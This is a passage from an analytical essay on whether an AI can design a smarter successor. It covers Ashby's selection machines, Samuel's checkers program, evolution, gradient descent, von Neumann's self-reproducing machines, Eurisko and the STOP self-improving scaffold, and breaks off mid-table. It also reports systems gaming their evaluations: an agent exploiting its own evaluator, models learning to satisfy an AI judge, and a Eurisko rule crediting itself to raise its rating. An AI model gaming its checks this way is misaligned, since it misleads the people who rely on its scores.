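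Superintelligence covers nearly all intellectual work, and most of that work has no final score. Suppose two AI systems each propose an economic policy. Their designers might prefer the system that writes more fluently, and it could take ten years to find out which policy was right. If a designer can't tell which system is better, it can't steer its designs towards better systems.

I think the sceptic's case is strongest on evaluation, because a system becomes harder to evaluate as it becomes more able, whereas the training procedure can stay the same. But a designer that improves its successors a little at a time only has to recognise the next small improvement, and never has to assess a mind far above its own.

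### What the mouse lacks

Vinding's point is that a mouse fails because it lacks abstract thought, not because the gap between it and a superintelligence is too wide. This also counts against the second premise. If that premise explained the failure, a mouse should be able to program anything at or below its own level, but it could not write the code even for a thermostat.

In his lecture, Winston describes other researchers' experiment with rats that suggests what might be missing. A rat in a rectangular room watches somebody hide food in one of the four corners, and the experimenter then spins the rat around to disorient it. Opposite corners of a rectangle look the same, so the rat searches both the correct corner and the one opposite, and nobody could do better with the same information. The experimenter then paints one wall blue, which makes the two corners distinguishable, but the rat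 still searches both.

Small children make the same mistake. Adults usually get it right, but when they have to repeat aloud a text that someone is reading to them, they do no better than the rat. They report that they saw the blue wall but couldn't use it. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke found that children start to succeed when they begin to use the words "left" and "right" themselves. By Winston's account, she concludes that people can combine different kinds of information, and that repeating the text interferes with this ability. Winston interprets the experiment differently, and thinks that the ability to build descriptions defines human intelligence.

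These were rats, and the explanation is open to dispute. If it is roughly right, a rodent can't combine "the wall is blue" with "the food is to the left of it". Even a very short program consists of conditions combined this way.

A mouse doesn't know how a program works, has no procedure for making one, and can't tell good code from bad. At most it could learn which of two feeding machines gives more food, but it couldn't build a third. Because it lacks every kind of understanding that might matter, we can't learn from its failure which kind a designer needs. Human engineers are a more informative case. They can't fully explain the networks they train, but with a training procedure and, for some tasks, a reliable test, they have built Go programs far better than any person.

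The second premise is therefore false if "understand" means knowing how the finished system works. If it means knowing a procedure for building the system, a designer does need to understand, but the sceptic must then show that the procedure for making a great mind is as hard to grasp as the mind itself. The mouse and raccoon examples give no reason to believe this.

### One brain or a whole civilisation

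François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, bases his scepticism on the historical record. His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), mainly argues that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself. In his view, civilisation does the designing, using books, computers, mathematics and science, over far more time than one person has.

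Chollet expects civilisation to create superhuman AI, perhaps over centuries. But he denies that this AI could then develop something greater than itself, which he thinks it could do "no more than any of us can". So by his account a designer can produce a mind that surpasses each of the people involved, and his argument gives little support to a sceptic who wants to show that humans can't build a superintelligence.

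The record is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Of the billions of people who have lived, almost all died before there were computers, and very few of the rest have tried to build an AI. No one person has designed an airliner from scratch either, but that is because an airliner takes so much work and inherited knowledge, not because it is more intelligent than its designers.

Yudkowsky disputes Chollet's step from humans to AI. The step would hold if, as a general rule, no single agent could get much further on a problem than civilisation has got with a lot of effort, but that rule is false. AlphaGo Zero took three days to overtake the knowledge of Go that players had built up over generations. Chollet would have to explain why building an AI is different from winning a game.

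One plausible explanation is that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games entirely on a computer, whereas AI research needs experiments that take time and computing power and can give ambiguous results. People also designed AlphaGo Zero's learning method and built the machines it ran on. Yudkowsky's reply refutes the general rule, but it doesn't show how well one AI could do the work of a research community.

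Like Vinding, Chollet argues that what an individual can achieve depends on the surrounding culture. This is a good reason not to treat the brain alone as the designer. But an AI can inherit a civilisation's knowledge too. Yudkowsky notes that the original AlphaGo started from a large collection of recorded human games and didn't need to grow up among human masters.

The AI also doesn't have to be a single brain. Boaz Barak agrees with Chollet that high intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals greatly influenced history. But he expects that scientific discovery would accelerate if somebody could simulate a population of average people, in greater numbers and at a higher speed. Chollet considers the pace of science so far linear, while Barak thinks it has been speeding up because people use each advance to make the next. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and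 quantum physics helps engineers build new computers.

Vinding cites the writer Ramez Naam's example of this kind of designer, the chip maker Intel. Intel's engineers work together and use computers to design better chips, which make better computers for the next round of design. The company can do what no employee could do alone, but this loop has not led to a sudden explosion of intelligence. The example is thus evidence about how fast such a loop runs, which is a separate matter from whether the designer understands its product.

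A group can build something that no member understands completely, as Intel does with its chips. One engineer may know the memory circuits and another the software that checks the layout, and each relies on the other's work. The company as a whole may still understand its chips, but people also build large neural networks, and no group can yet explain everything such a network has learned.

Larger groups are not always better designers. In a game that Yudkowsky cites, Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who were led by four chess masters and coordinated their moves in an online forum. Yudkowsky blames the group's loss on the slowness of human speech. The task probably matters too, because choosing a chess move is hard to divide among thousands of people, whereas different teams can design different parts of a chip at the same time.

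The fact that AI is designed collectively does support a limited kind of scepticism. There is little reason to expect that an AI about as capable as one person, working alone, could replace the research community that produced it. Calling it "human-level" makes the task sound easier than it is. This doubt would not apply to a million copies with access to the same libraries and computers, provided they could divide up the work and check one another's results.

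But the same point undermines the comparison with a mouse. A thousand mice are no better at programming than one, because they can't write anything down, divide up a design or learn from what an earlier mouse discovered. People can do all of this, so the human designer in the analogy is a civilisation with several thousand years of records.

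## How trial, selection and training can outdo the designer

In 1952 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, published an article that asked whether a mechanical chess player can outplay its designer. His more general question was whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby thought it could, as long as the machine used information from its own experience, though a famous argument for the existence of God assumes that it can't. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter by the editors of a collection of his papers, concludes that the true designer of such a machine is the person who built it together with the environment that sends it information.

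The sceptic's second premise treats the designer as the only source of the design. If Ashby is right, there is another.

### Selecting a selector

Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) explains how builders who are "quite averagely human" could make a machine that solves problems beyond the human intellect. Ashby starts from the claim that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from all the possible ones, and that producing possible answers takes no intelligence. He calculates that if the left and right bounces of air molecules are read as a code, a cubic centimetre of air produces the 13-symbol equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 over a hundred thousand times a second, though it produces false equations just as readily. A child who learns mathematics becomes more selective and writes fewer equations, because they stop writing the false ones.

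*Selection* here means generating many candidates and keeping those that score best on a test. Ashby argues that a machine can do more than its designer, against the objection that it can select only what the designer made it select. He compares this objection to a mistake medieval engineers could have made. They knew that no machine worked by a man could give out more work than he put in, and they could have concluded that no machine would ever amplify a man's strength. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps a whole factory running, because the little energy he puts in releases the much larger energy of the coal.

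A designer can do something similar by choosing a selector, which then makes further choices. Ashby imagines that he needs a plumber, knows only Brown and Green, and decides to ring Green. That is a choice between two options, or one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a choice of 15.6 bits.

The secretary's extra bits come from the directory, which other people compiled. Ashby's amplifier must also get its extra bits from somewhere, so whenever a machine outdoes its designer, we should be able to find their source.

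Ashby had built a small machine of this kind, the Homeostat. It had four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another, and four needles that were supposed to stay in the middle. Whenever the needles drifted, the machine changed its own settings at random, using about 300,000 combinations taken from a table of random numbers, until it found one that kept all four steady. Keeping needles still is an easy task, but the machine found combinations that Ashby had not worked out beforehand.

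### A hundred yes-or-no choices

Ashby expected readers to object that such a search would take far too long, and some searches would. The example below and its arithmetic are the author's own.

Suppose a design consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, which makes 2^100 possible designs, or about 1.3 × 10^30. The designer doesn't know what any choice does, but has a machine that builds any design and scores it. If each choice changes the score by a fixed amount regardless of the others, the designer can start with any design, change each choice in turn, and keep only the changes that raise the score. After about 100 tests, it will have the best possible design.

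Now suppose that every design scores zero except the one with the complete right combination. The designer can only try one design after another, and on average it will need about 6 × 10^29 tries. At a billion tries a second, that would take 20 trillion years.

Many cases lie in between. For example, the choices might fall into ten groups of ten, so that the designer has to try all 1,024 combinations within each group but can deal with the groups separately.

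| How the choices affect the score | Tests needed | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| Each choice independently | About 100 | Under two minutes |
| In ten separate groups of ten | At most 10,240 | Under three hours |
| Only the complete right combination scores | About 6 × 10^29 on average | 2 × 10^22 years |

The designer is equally ignorant in all three rows, but the *evaluation signal*, the measurement used to judge whether a change was an improvement, differs. When the choices are independent, every test settles one of them permanently. But if only one combination scores, a failed test rules out a single design and doesn't help the designer choose what to try next.

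Real measurements also vary by chance. If this variation is ten times as large as the effect of one choice, the designer has to repeat each test several hundred times to be fairly sure of the answer, so the 100 tests become tens of thousands.

Ashby compares the same extremes in a larger case, with a thousand components and a hundred options for each. Testing every combination would take 100^1000 trials, but choosing each component separately takes 100,000, or a little over a day at one trial a second. He also works out that no search can be faster than writing the answer down in binary. For 2^100 designs the answer has 100 digits, so the designer in the top row is about as fast as any designer could be.

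Ashby was hopeful about real problems because small changes in the world usually have small effects. An aircraft designer can adjust a wing little by little and watch how its strength and weight change. In chess, moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position. Ashby most wanted to solve a social problem. He imagined a machine that would find a stable economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed. Nobody has built such a machine, presumably partly because nobody can test economies at a rate of one a second.

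### Samuel's checkers program

The best early demonstration is Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), which reports that a computer can learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program.

The program looked a few moves ahead, scored each position it could reach, and chose its move assuming the opponent would always make the best reply. The score was a weighted sum of features of the position, such as how freely the pieces could move. Samuel didn't know the right weights, or even whether most of the features were good or bad, so the program had to learn this itself.

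It did so partly by comparing two scores for the same position, one calculated directly from the formula and the other by looking ahead and applying the formula to later positions. The look-ahead score is more reliable even when the formula is poor, because it reflects captures that are about to happen. When the two scores differed, the program adjusted the formula's weights to bring the direct score closer to the look-ahead score.

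Samuel's program also used selection. One player, Alpha, kept changing its weights while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed, and the two played each other. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed three times, the program made a drastic and arbitrary change to Alpha's formula, in case Alpha had got stuck at a point where every small change made it worse. Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied its weights, since Alpha could win a single game by luck.

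The checkers program played extremely poorly in its first seven games. After 28 games, people who played it described it as "a better-than-average player", though it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner. The learning routine took 650 instructions, fewer than half as many as the input and output routines.

Besides those instructions, Samuel gave the program the rules, a list of 38 features to choose from, and a fixed assumption that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent. If that assumption were reversed, the program would learn to get better at losing its pieces. Without it, Samuel notes, the program might learn something irrelevant to the game, such as counting the squares on the board. That count never changes, so the direct score would always match the look-ahead score.

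Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, says the program eventually reached the level of a good county player, far above Samuel himself, and that this helped to discredit the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in". But Michie also describes scoring formulas of this kind as a way to bring in human knowledge "through the back door". Samuel himself defended the doctrine in 1960, insisting that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" and that any intentions a machine seems to have are those of its programmer (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*).

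The two positions are compatible. Samuel was writing about the program's aims, which he had set. The program gained its skill from the games it played, and Samuel couldn't have supplied that skill because he didn't have it himself.

A program can outplay its designer only where the designer's knowledge is incomplete. Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, adapted from a December 1959 lecture, contrasts chess and checkers with ticktacktoe, where a player can consider every possibility and prepare a defence against the best moves. A ticktacktoe program therefore has nothing left to discover. AI design is more like checkers, because a designer can't consider every possibility.

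### What evolution shows

Evolution is a search with no designer. Mutation supplies the candidates, and survival and reproduction test them. This process produced humans, so such a search can produce intelligence.

It is harder to infer from evolution how difficult the task is. Chalmers and others have argued that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers can probably do it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a flaw in this reasoning. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Everyone who can ask the question lives where evolution succeeded, so its success here doesn't by itself show that success is common.

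How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under one common set of assumptions, our existence supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, though some people will distrust a conclusion that depends so little on the evidence. Under the alternatives, Shulman and Bostrom find that the evolutionary record is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But the record rules out many specific ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, so they think evolution should still make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

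Slides by Shulman on the same subject apply this to animals. Octopuses, crows and elephants all seem to have reached their level of intelligence fairly easily from an ancestor that resembled a flatworm. But that ancestor may have happened to have a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend, or the step from these animals to human intelligence may be hard. If that step is hard, building a mouse-level system would be the easy part of the project.

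Shulman and Bostrom also estimate how much computation it would take to repeat the search on a computer. They estimate that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons in total, and suppose that a simulation covers a billion years of evolution in one year. That would take between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations a second. The fastest computer at the time could do 10^16, and they think that even another century of hardware progress would not close the gap. Testing usually takes most of the computation in such a search, because each candidate brain has to develop and learn before anyone can tell how good it is.

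Engineers could be much more efficient than evolution, which was not directed at intelligence and involved a lot of selection for other things, such as success in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether engineers would be more efficient by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. AI companies are not trying to repeat evolution, so this uncertainty matters less than it might seem. They use a search that gets far more information from each test.

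### Gradient descent

Evolution tests random changes, whereas gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all of today's AI, calculates which small change will help before making it.

An invented network has a single adjustable number, or weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. The training data contain one example, in which the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is too low by 4. Raising w would raise the output, so a simple rule is to add to w one-tenth of the error times the input, here 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8. Now w is 1.8, the output is 3.6 and the error is 2.4. The rule then adds 0.48, which brings w to 2.28 and the output to 4.56. After more rounds, w settles very close to 3, a number that appears nowhere in the code.

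A large language model has billions of weights. Backpropagation calculates all at once which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and it takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. In the 100-choice example, this would be like being told with every score which way to move each choice. Backpropagation is useful only if a small change in a weight makes a small change in the error, which is the condition that made Ashby hopeful. The search can also stall where no small change helps, as Samuel's could.

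A language model is first tested on predicting the next word of a document. The document already contains the answer, so nobody has to mark the predictions, and training can use trillions of them.

### Self-play

A program that learns by self-play produces its own data, so it is not limited to imitating people, as someone might argue a model trained on human text is.

AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program, started with a neural network whose weights were random. For any position, the network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. Before each move, the program used the network to explore how the game might continue, and this usually led it to a better move than the network had suggested. After each game, gradient descent adjusted the network so that its suggestions came closer to the moves the exploration had chosen, and its estimates came closer to the actual result. The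 program then used the improved network in the next games.

The program could therefore always copy a slightly better player, which was itself with time to look ahead. Samuel had done the same when he corrected the direct score with the look-ahead score. The opponent also improved at the same rate, so the games never became too easy to learn from. This training depended on being able to determine who had won with certainty and little computation.

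### What it means to write the code

The code for a neural network specifies how the weights connect, how to measure the error and how to change the weights in response. An experienced programmer can write a small version in a few hundred lines, although the software that runs training on thousands of chips is much longer. The trained system's abilities lie in the weights, which no one writes by hand.

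If training can produce a superintelligence, the designer has to write a training program rather than write the superintelligence line by line. For a language model, training also requires an enormous quantity of human writing and the electricity to process it. By Ashby's reckoning, the model's designers include everyone whose text is in the data.

This undermines the mouse analogy, which gets much of its force from imagining a small mind trying to write down the contents of a large one. But a short program isn't necessarily easy to find. Samuel's 650 instructions of 36 bits each total 23,400 bits, and there are 2^23,400 strings of that length. Most changes to a working program break it, so code is much more like the bottom row of the table than weights are. People found their training programs by understanding something about learning and through a lot of trial and error.

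### When the test is poor

How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* describes how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex used simulated evolution around the turn of the century to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. Their software connected transistors at random, kept the arrangements whose output came closest to a regular pulse, and varied those again. After many generations, the evolved circuit produced a clean wave, but it contained no oscillator. It was using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up the signal from other computers in the room.

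The circuit did something its designers had not thought of, so in one sense it outdid them. But they wanted an oscillator and had tested for a signal, and the circuit they got would presumably have been useless away from those computers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Many AI developers now use one language model to judge another's work, because no program can check whether an essay is good. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports an attempt to make such a judge more reliable. In four of the six rounds, the researchers rewrote what the judge should look for, without any progress. The only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge had to write its answer. They conclude that if satisfying the judge is easier to learn than reaching the real goal, a system will tend to learn to satisfy the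 judge. They tested this on only one benchmark, but Samuel's worry about counting squares is the same problem on a small scale.

One recommendation is to base the final decision on fixed mechanical checks where they exist, but reliable checks can require too much computation. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) cites the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The proofs required so much computation that it never made a single change. A useful evaluation signal has to be both trustworthy and quick to compute, and Go is unusual in having one.

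The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement come from areas with the most reliable checks, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. It describes this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. It also describes an experiment in which language models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models were mostly rewording what they had. A single outside check in the third round restarted their progress.

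Even a good test can become less reliable as an agent trains against it. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) models an agent that trains against its own internal evaluator. At first, changes that raise the internal score also tend to raise the true score. As training goes on, the agent exploits the evaluator's mistakes and the two scores diverge, faster if the updates are large. The expected gain falls to zero once agreement between the scores drops below a certain level. To keep improving, the agent needs a better evaluator from time to time, which might come from new human data or a stronger teacher. The decay is an assumption of the model, not a measured result, though it fits the other evidence.

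*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that when a system evaluates changes to itself, no test can close the gap completely unless both the evaluation and the changes the system may propose are limited.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) applies this problem to the intelligence explosion. Reed imagines AI systems that have taken over AI research and improve themselves inside a datacentre, cut off from the rest of the economy. They could measure their progress only against the tests they had. Their scores would rise quickly, and they would seem to be approaching superintelligence while mainly getting better at the tests.

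The argument is that programmers left behind a vast record of actual programs, so a model that learns to predict the record learns to program, while for most other work we have only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games, and notes that there is no public archive of how to negotiate with a militia. Being able to learn more from less data doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist.

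Ashby recommended simulation as a way round this. He pointed out that Adams and Leverrier found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, whereas a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. They could do so because they had an accurate theory of gravity. Reed doubts that anyone could simulate a market so well, because buyers reveal what they want only when somebody offers them something. He reports that even in programming, where tests are plentiful, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of software repair.

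I find this persuasive about work whose results only the outside world can judge, but less so as a general rule. Reed argues that the makers of an AI that learns as it goes would need a varied set of real problems to judge its learning method, as evolution had. But evolution tested our ancestors' brains on finding food and getting on with other apes, and produced brains that can also do calculus and physics. Passing one set of tests can therefore bring abilities that the tests never measured, and nobody knows how far AI training will do the same. Reed does expect superintelligence to come, but more slowly, through AI systems that work in the real economy, where companies already use their systems.

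### A mouse at the switches

A mouse-level system could run a search of this kind if somebody else set it up. For example, a mouse's cage could have 100 switches, each connected to one choice in a design, and a feeder that gives more food when the design scores higher. If the choices are independent and the mouse is patient enough, it may well leave most of the switches in the right position. It would then have picked one of the best of 10^30 designs without knowing that it was designing something.

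But the mouse adds almost nothing. A device that flips a switch at random and flips it back if the score drops would do the job more reliably, and Ashby got his variation from a table of random numbers. Whoever set up the system did the work by deciding what the switches should control, connecting the feeder to a useful score, and building the machine that tests each design. If the design were an AI system, someone would also have to pay for the training runs.

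A mouse can't write the program for such a search, and it couldn't easily find it by chance, because most random changes to code break it. The systems that now search for better AI code start from working programs and use models that can already write code. Evolution produced intelligence without a programmer, but it took hundreds of millions of years of trials across a whole planet.

Human engineers have been setting up such searches since the 1950s.

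## Whether self-improvement needs a minimum level of ability

Engineers, unlike mice, can set up a search that finds better designs than they could work out themselves. Somewhere between the two, there may be a minimum level of design ability needed to start the chain of designers. A sceptic who uses this to support the third premise has to show that such a minimum exists and that the AI in question falls below it.

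### Von Neumann's critical size

In a December 1949 lecture at the University of Illinois, published posthumously in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), the mathematician John von Neumann said that two opposite statements can each seem obvious. One is that living things reproduce, and that over many generations their descendants have become far more elaborate. The other is that a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes. To build machine B, machine A seems to need a complete description of B as well as rules for doing the work, so A must contain more than B. Each generation of machines would then be simpler than the one before.

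Von Neumann thought that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only machines simpler than itself. He thought a machine above that minimum can build others that are as complicated as itself or more so, and that the process "can become explosive".

He supported this with a design for a machine that floats in a container among an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of part, such as girders, muscles and switches. The machine carries a chain of girders that encodes a description of some machine X, and it has three components. The constructor, A, reads the description and builds X from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes. The copier, B, duplicates the description. The controller, C, has B copy the description, then has A build X from one copy, and finally attaches the other copy to X and releases them. If X is A + B + C, the result is a second machine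 with its own description, which it can use to reproduce in the same way.

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine uses its description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it like any other chain. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) explains that a constructor alone produces offspring with no description, which can't reproduce, while a copier alone produces more descriptions but no machine to use them.

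If the description also covers a fourth device, D, that the first machine lacks, the offspring will be A + B + C + D, which has more working parts than the machine that built it. So a maker need not be more complicated than its product. But the plan for D was already in the description, so the machine did not invent it. In von Neumann's account, new plans come from random errors in the description. An error in the plan for A, B or C leaves the next generation sterile, while an error in the plan for D gives later generations a changed D. Selection would still have to separate the improvements from the other changes.

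Von Neumann acknowledged that nobody knew how to measure "complication", by which he meant the ability to do difficult things. He used the number of parts as a crude substitute and thought the minimum number was in the millions, but he had no good estimate. In a later manuscript he asked whether machines could go on building more complicated and more efficient machines, but promised only a limited answer because "efficiency" had no clear definition. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) adds that a machine can meet his criterion for self-reproduction without its descendants ever evolving. His own detailed design has no source of variation, so its copies would all be alike.

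*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, a 2008 paper, makes the threshold precise by replacing complication with "generation rank". In simplified terms, a machine's rank is the number of further generations it can start. A machine that can build no other machine has rank 0, one that can build only machines of rank 0 has rank 1, and so on. The child of a rank 3 machine therefore has at most rank 2, its grandchild has at most rank 1, and the line soon dies out. The paper proves that in most cases rank falls from parent to offspring and never recovers, and that a line avoids this if and only if its founder's rank meets a threshold. It then derives the minimum information needed to specify such a founder. Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011) later published the theory in a journal.

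The minimum level of ability can apply to a group rather than to each member. *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (2018) considers robots that have to work together to build another. It defines a set of machines as self-replicating if the set, given suitable resources, produces the same set again. A robot that could build nothing alone might therefore belong to a group that reproduces indefinitely.

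Neither von Neumann's argument nor the theory of generation rank is about intelligence, and a system can be well above von Neumann's threshold for reproduction with no design ability at all. Mice produce more mice, but no mouse could explain how or write a program. Even a very short program can reproduce. A quine prints its own source code, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) gives a one-line example with the same structure as von Neumann's machine. It can be that short because the computer running it carries out almost all the steps needed to make the copy. Von Neumann had warned that the minimum depends on what one counts as a part.

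### The bootstrap fallacy

AI researchers had a more direct reason to suspect a threshold. Their own learning programs kept "running out of steam" at a disappointingly low level. According to Hall, many of them concluded that no machine can improve itself without limit, and this view, called the "bootstrap fallacy", still had a fairly strong following in 2007.

Hall accepts that this is true of many particular programs and asks whether it is true of all possible ones. He uses "universality" for the level of ability, if there is one, at which a program can improve itself indefinitely. This requires more than the ability to build an equal. People might build an AI exactly as clever as they are, which could then build another just as clever, and so on, without any of them ever building a cleverer one.

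He reports several arguments against universality. Chimpanzees will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it, and people seem to learn in fixed phases that come to an end. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside the area their programmers had defined, while more general programs gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them in. Research on programs that write programs was strong until about 1980 and then faded. A theoretical argument is that any learner needs a built-in preference for certain kinds of answer. A strong preference makes learning fast but limits what can be learned, while a weak one makes learning too slow for large problems.

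Hall thinks these arguments mostly generalise from brains and programs that were below the level needed for indefinite self-improvement. If there is such a threshold, we should expect a long record of failures below it, and that record doesn't show what would happen above it. He also offers evolution as a counterexample. It faces the same kind of search as a learning program, so by the sceptics' reasoning it should never have got past single-celled life.

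Hall finds an argument about science most compelling. Each scientist has limited memory and a limited lifespan, and many get stuck in their assumptions, but the scientific community has no visible limit on what it can learn because somebody eventually tries a different assumption. Hall concludes that the community has universality. He adds that if people can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them.

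But science is only a few centuries old, so the lack of a visible limit is weak evidence that there is none. The last step also requires the machines to be good enough to do research. Hall suspects that the average human mind is just below universality and that an AI would have to reach the level of a research scientist, which he puts at an IQ of about 140. He considers this a reason to expect any takeoff to be slower than some writers feared. He admits that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate, so the figure is little more than a guess.

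Hall also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. That reason no longer holds, since language models have been able to write useful code, including code that improves other code, since at least 2023.

### Eurisko

Supporters of the bootstrap fallacy most often cited two programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Hall finds this ironic because he thinks the programs came closest to the kind of learning everyone wanted.

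The earlier program, AM, started with elementary ideas about sets and a collection of rules of thumb for finding interesting new ideas. It found concepts such as prime numbers, but then found little else. Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained that AM had done well partly because it wrote its definitions in the programming language Lisp. Short mathematical definitions are also short in Lisp, and a small change to one often gives another meaningful definition. As the definitions grew longer, most changes to them gave nonsense, so making small changes was no longer a good way to find new ideas.

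AM's rules of thumb were fixed, but its successor, Eurisko, could apply its rules to the rules themselves, so it could in principle get better at finding improvements. In its best-known success, Lenat used it to design a fleet that won a national space war game tournament in 1981. He won again the next year, after the organisers had changed the game's rules.

How much of this Eurisko did on its own is debatable. Lenat ran the program overnight, looked through its results in the morning and steered it towards the promising ones. He credited himself with about 60% of the victory and the program with 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. Some of Eurisko's changes to itself were worthless. For example, one rule gained a high rating by listing itself among those responsible for other rules' discoveries. Lenat never published the program's code, so other researchers couldn't easily check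 how far it would have got without him.

Eurisko improved before it stalled, which matters for the third premise because a system below the threshold would never have started improving. Its history is therefore better evidence for shrinking gains, the other way a chain of designers can fail, than for a threshold at the first step. It also suggests that a program can contribute a lot to a design while being far less intelligent than the person it works with.

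### Whether human level is special

Some people put the minimum at the level of the programmers who wrote the AI. They reason that skilled programmers have already made all the improvements they could find, so an AI that is worse at programming than they are will not find any more. If they are right, self-improvement requires human-level AI, and a mouse-level AI could not do it.

Toby Walsh objects that there is nothing special about the human level of intelligence. Human brains evolved for reasons unrelated to AI research, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if improving an AI required exactly human-level ability.

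One reply is that human level matters because an AI has to compete with human programmers. If a cleverer species had written the first programs, an AI would have had to match that species to make a difference. This explains why a threshold at human level would not be a coincidence, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that an AI less able than its programmers may add little to what they can do. Such an AI might still be able to improve some things.

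Programmers also don't usually find every improvement within their reach. They run out of time or money, or they stop when the program is good enough. A weaker programmer who tries ten thousand small changes may find one that they missed. Arthur Samuel's checkers program found better weights than Samuel had, although it was far less intelligent than he was.

Hall infers from different evidence that our ancestors crossed a mental watershed and acquired a general ability to learn. Humans and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, yet humans live all over the planet and chimps are endangered. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but Hall says their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years. Vinding's view, that humans gained language and a culture that builds on itself, would also explain much of this evidence.

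If there was such a watershed, mice never crossed it. Whether a language model has crossed it is less clear. The model learned to use human language rather than evolving it, and has absorbed much of what people have written. It could lack much of human intelligence and still have the part that programming requires.

### A dog that thinks fast

A designer below the threshold might try to make up for its weakness with speed or numbers. In 1993, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge cast doubt on this by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Walsh uses the same example against the idea that fast computers will bring superintelligence, saying that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess.

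Hall also distinguishes speed from the limit on what a mind can learn, though he finds this hard to do consistently. He expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times faster for the same money. It could then read a book in one second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, and most people would call it superhuman. Hall wonders whether an AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done at that speed, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially.

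Speed helps only if each attempt has some chance of success, even a small one. Suppose a designer has one chance in 10,000 of finding an improvement each time it tries. After 30,000 independent attempts, it has about a 95% chance of having found at least one. At one attempt a day, that takes 82 years, but a thousand copies could do it in a month.

Extra attempts also need a reliable test to pick out the good one, and a dog could neither write good code nor recognise it.

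So an apparent threshold of intelligence may partly be a limit on the number of attempts and the quality of the test. Vinge's example is convincing because a dog lacks the relevant ability altogether, but it provides little evidence about a system that writes mediocre code and sometimes gets it right.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) gave several language models of different strength the same starting program and asked each to improve it. This experiment is very close to the mouse thought experiment.

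The program was a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls a language model and does something with its answers. This one was an "improver". It took a solution to some task, asked the model for several better versions, scored each of them, and returned the best. Because the improver is itself a program, it can be the solution that needs improving. In each round, the current improver therefore worked on its own code, and its result became the improver for the next round:

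I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model, which never changes. The score û is the average quality of the solutions an improver produces on a set of other tasks.

The main task was to find a hidden rule for labeling strings of ten binary digits. Each label says whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. The solution had to predict the labels without being given the positions, and a few of the labels it learned from were wrong. The researchers chose this task because it is difficult, quick to score and not very well known, so the model was less likely to have seen a solution.

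The average score on new examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, though not steadily in every run. The average fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

The researchers then took one of the better improvers that GPT-4 had produced, after four rounds, and tried it on five tasks it had not worked on:

| Task | Score with the original improver | Score with the improved one |
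|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
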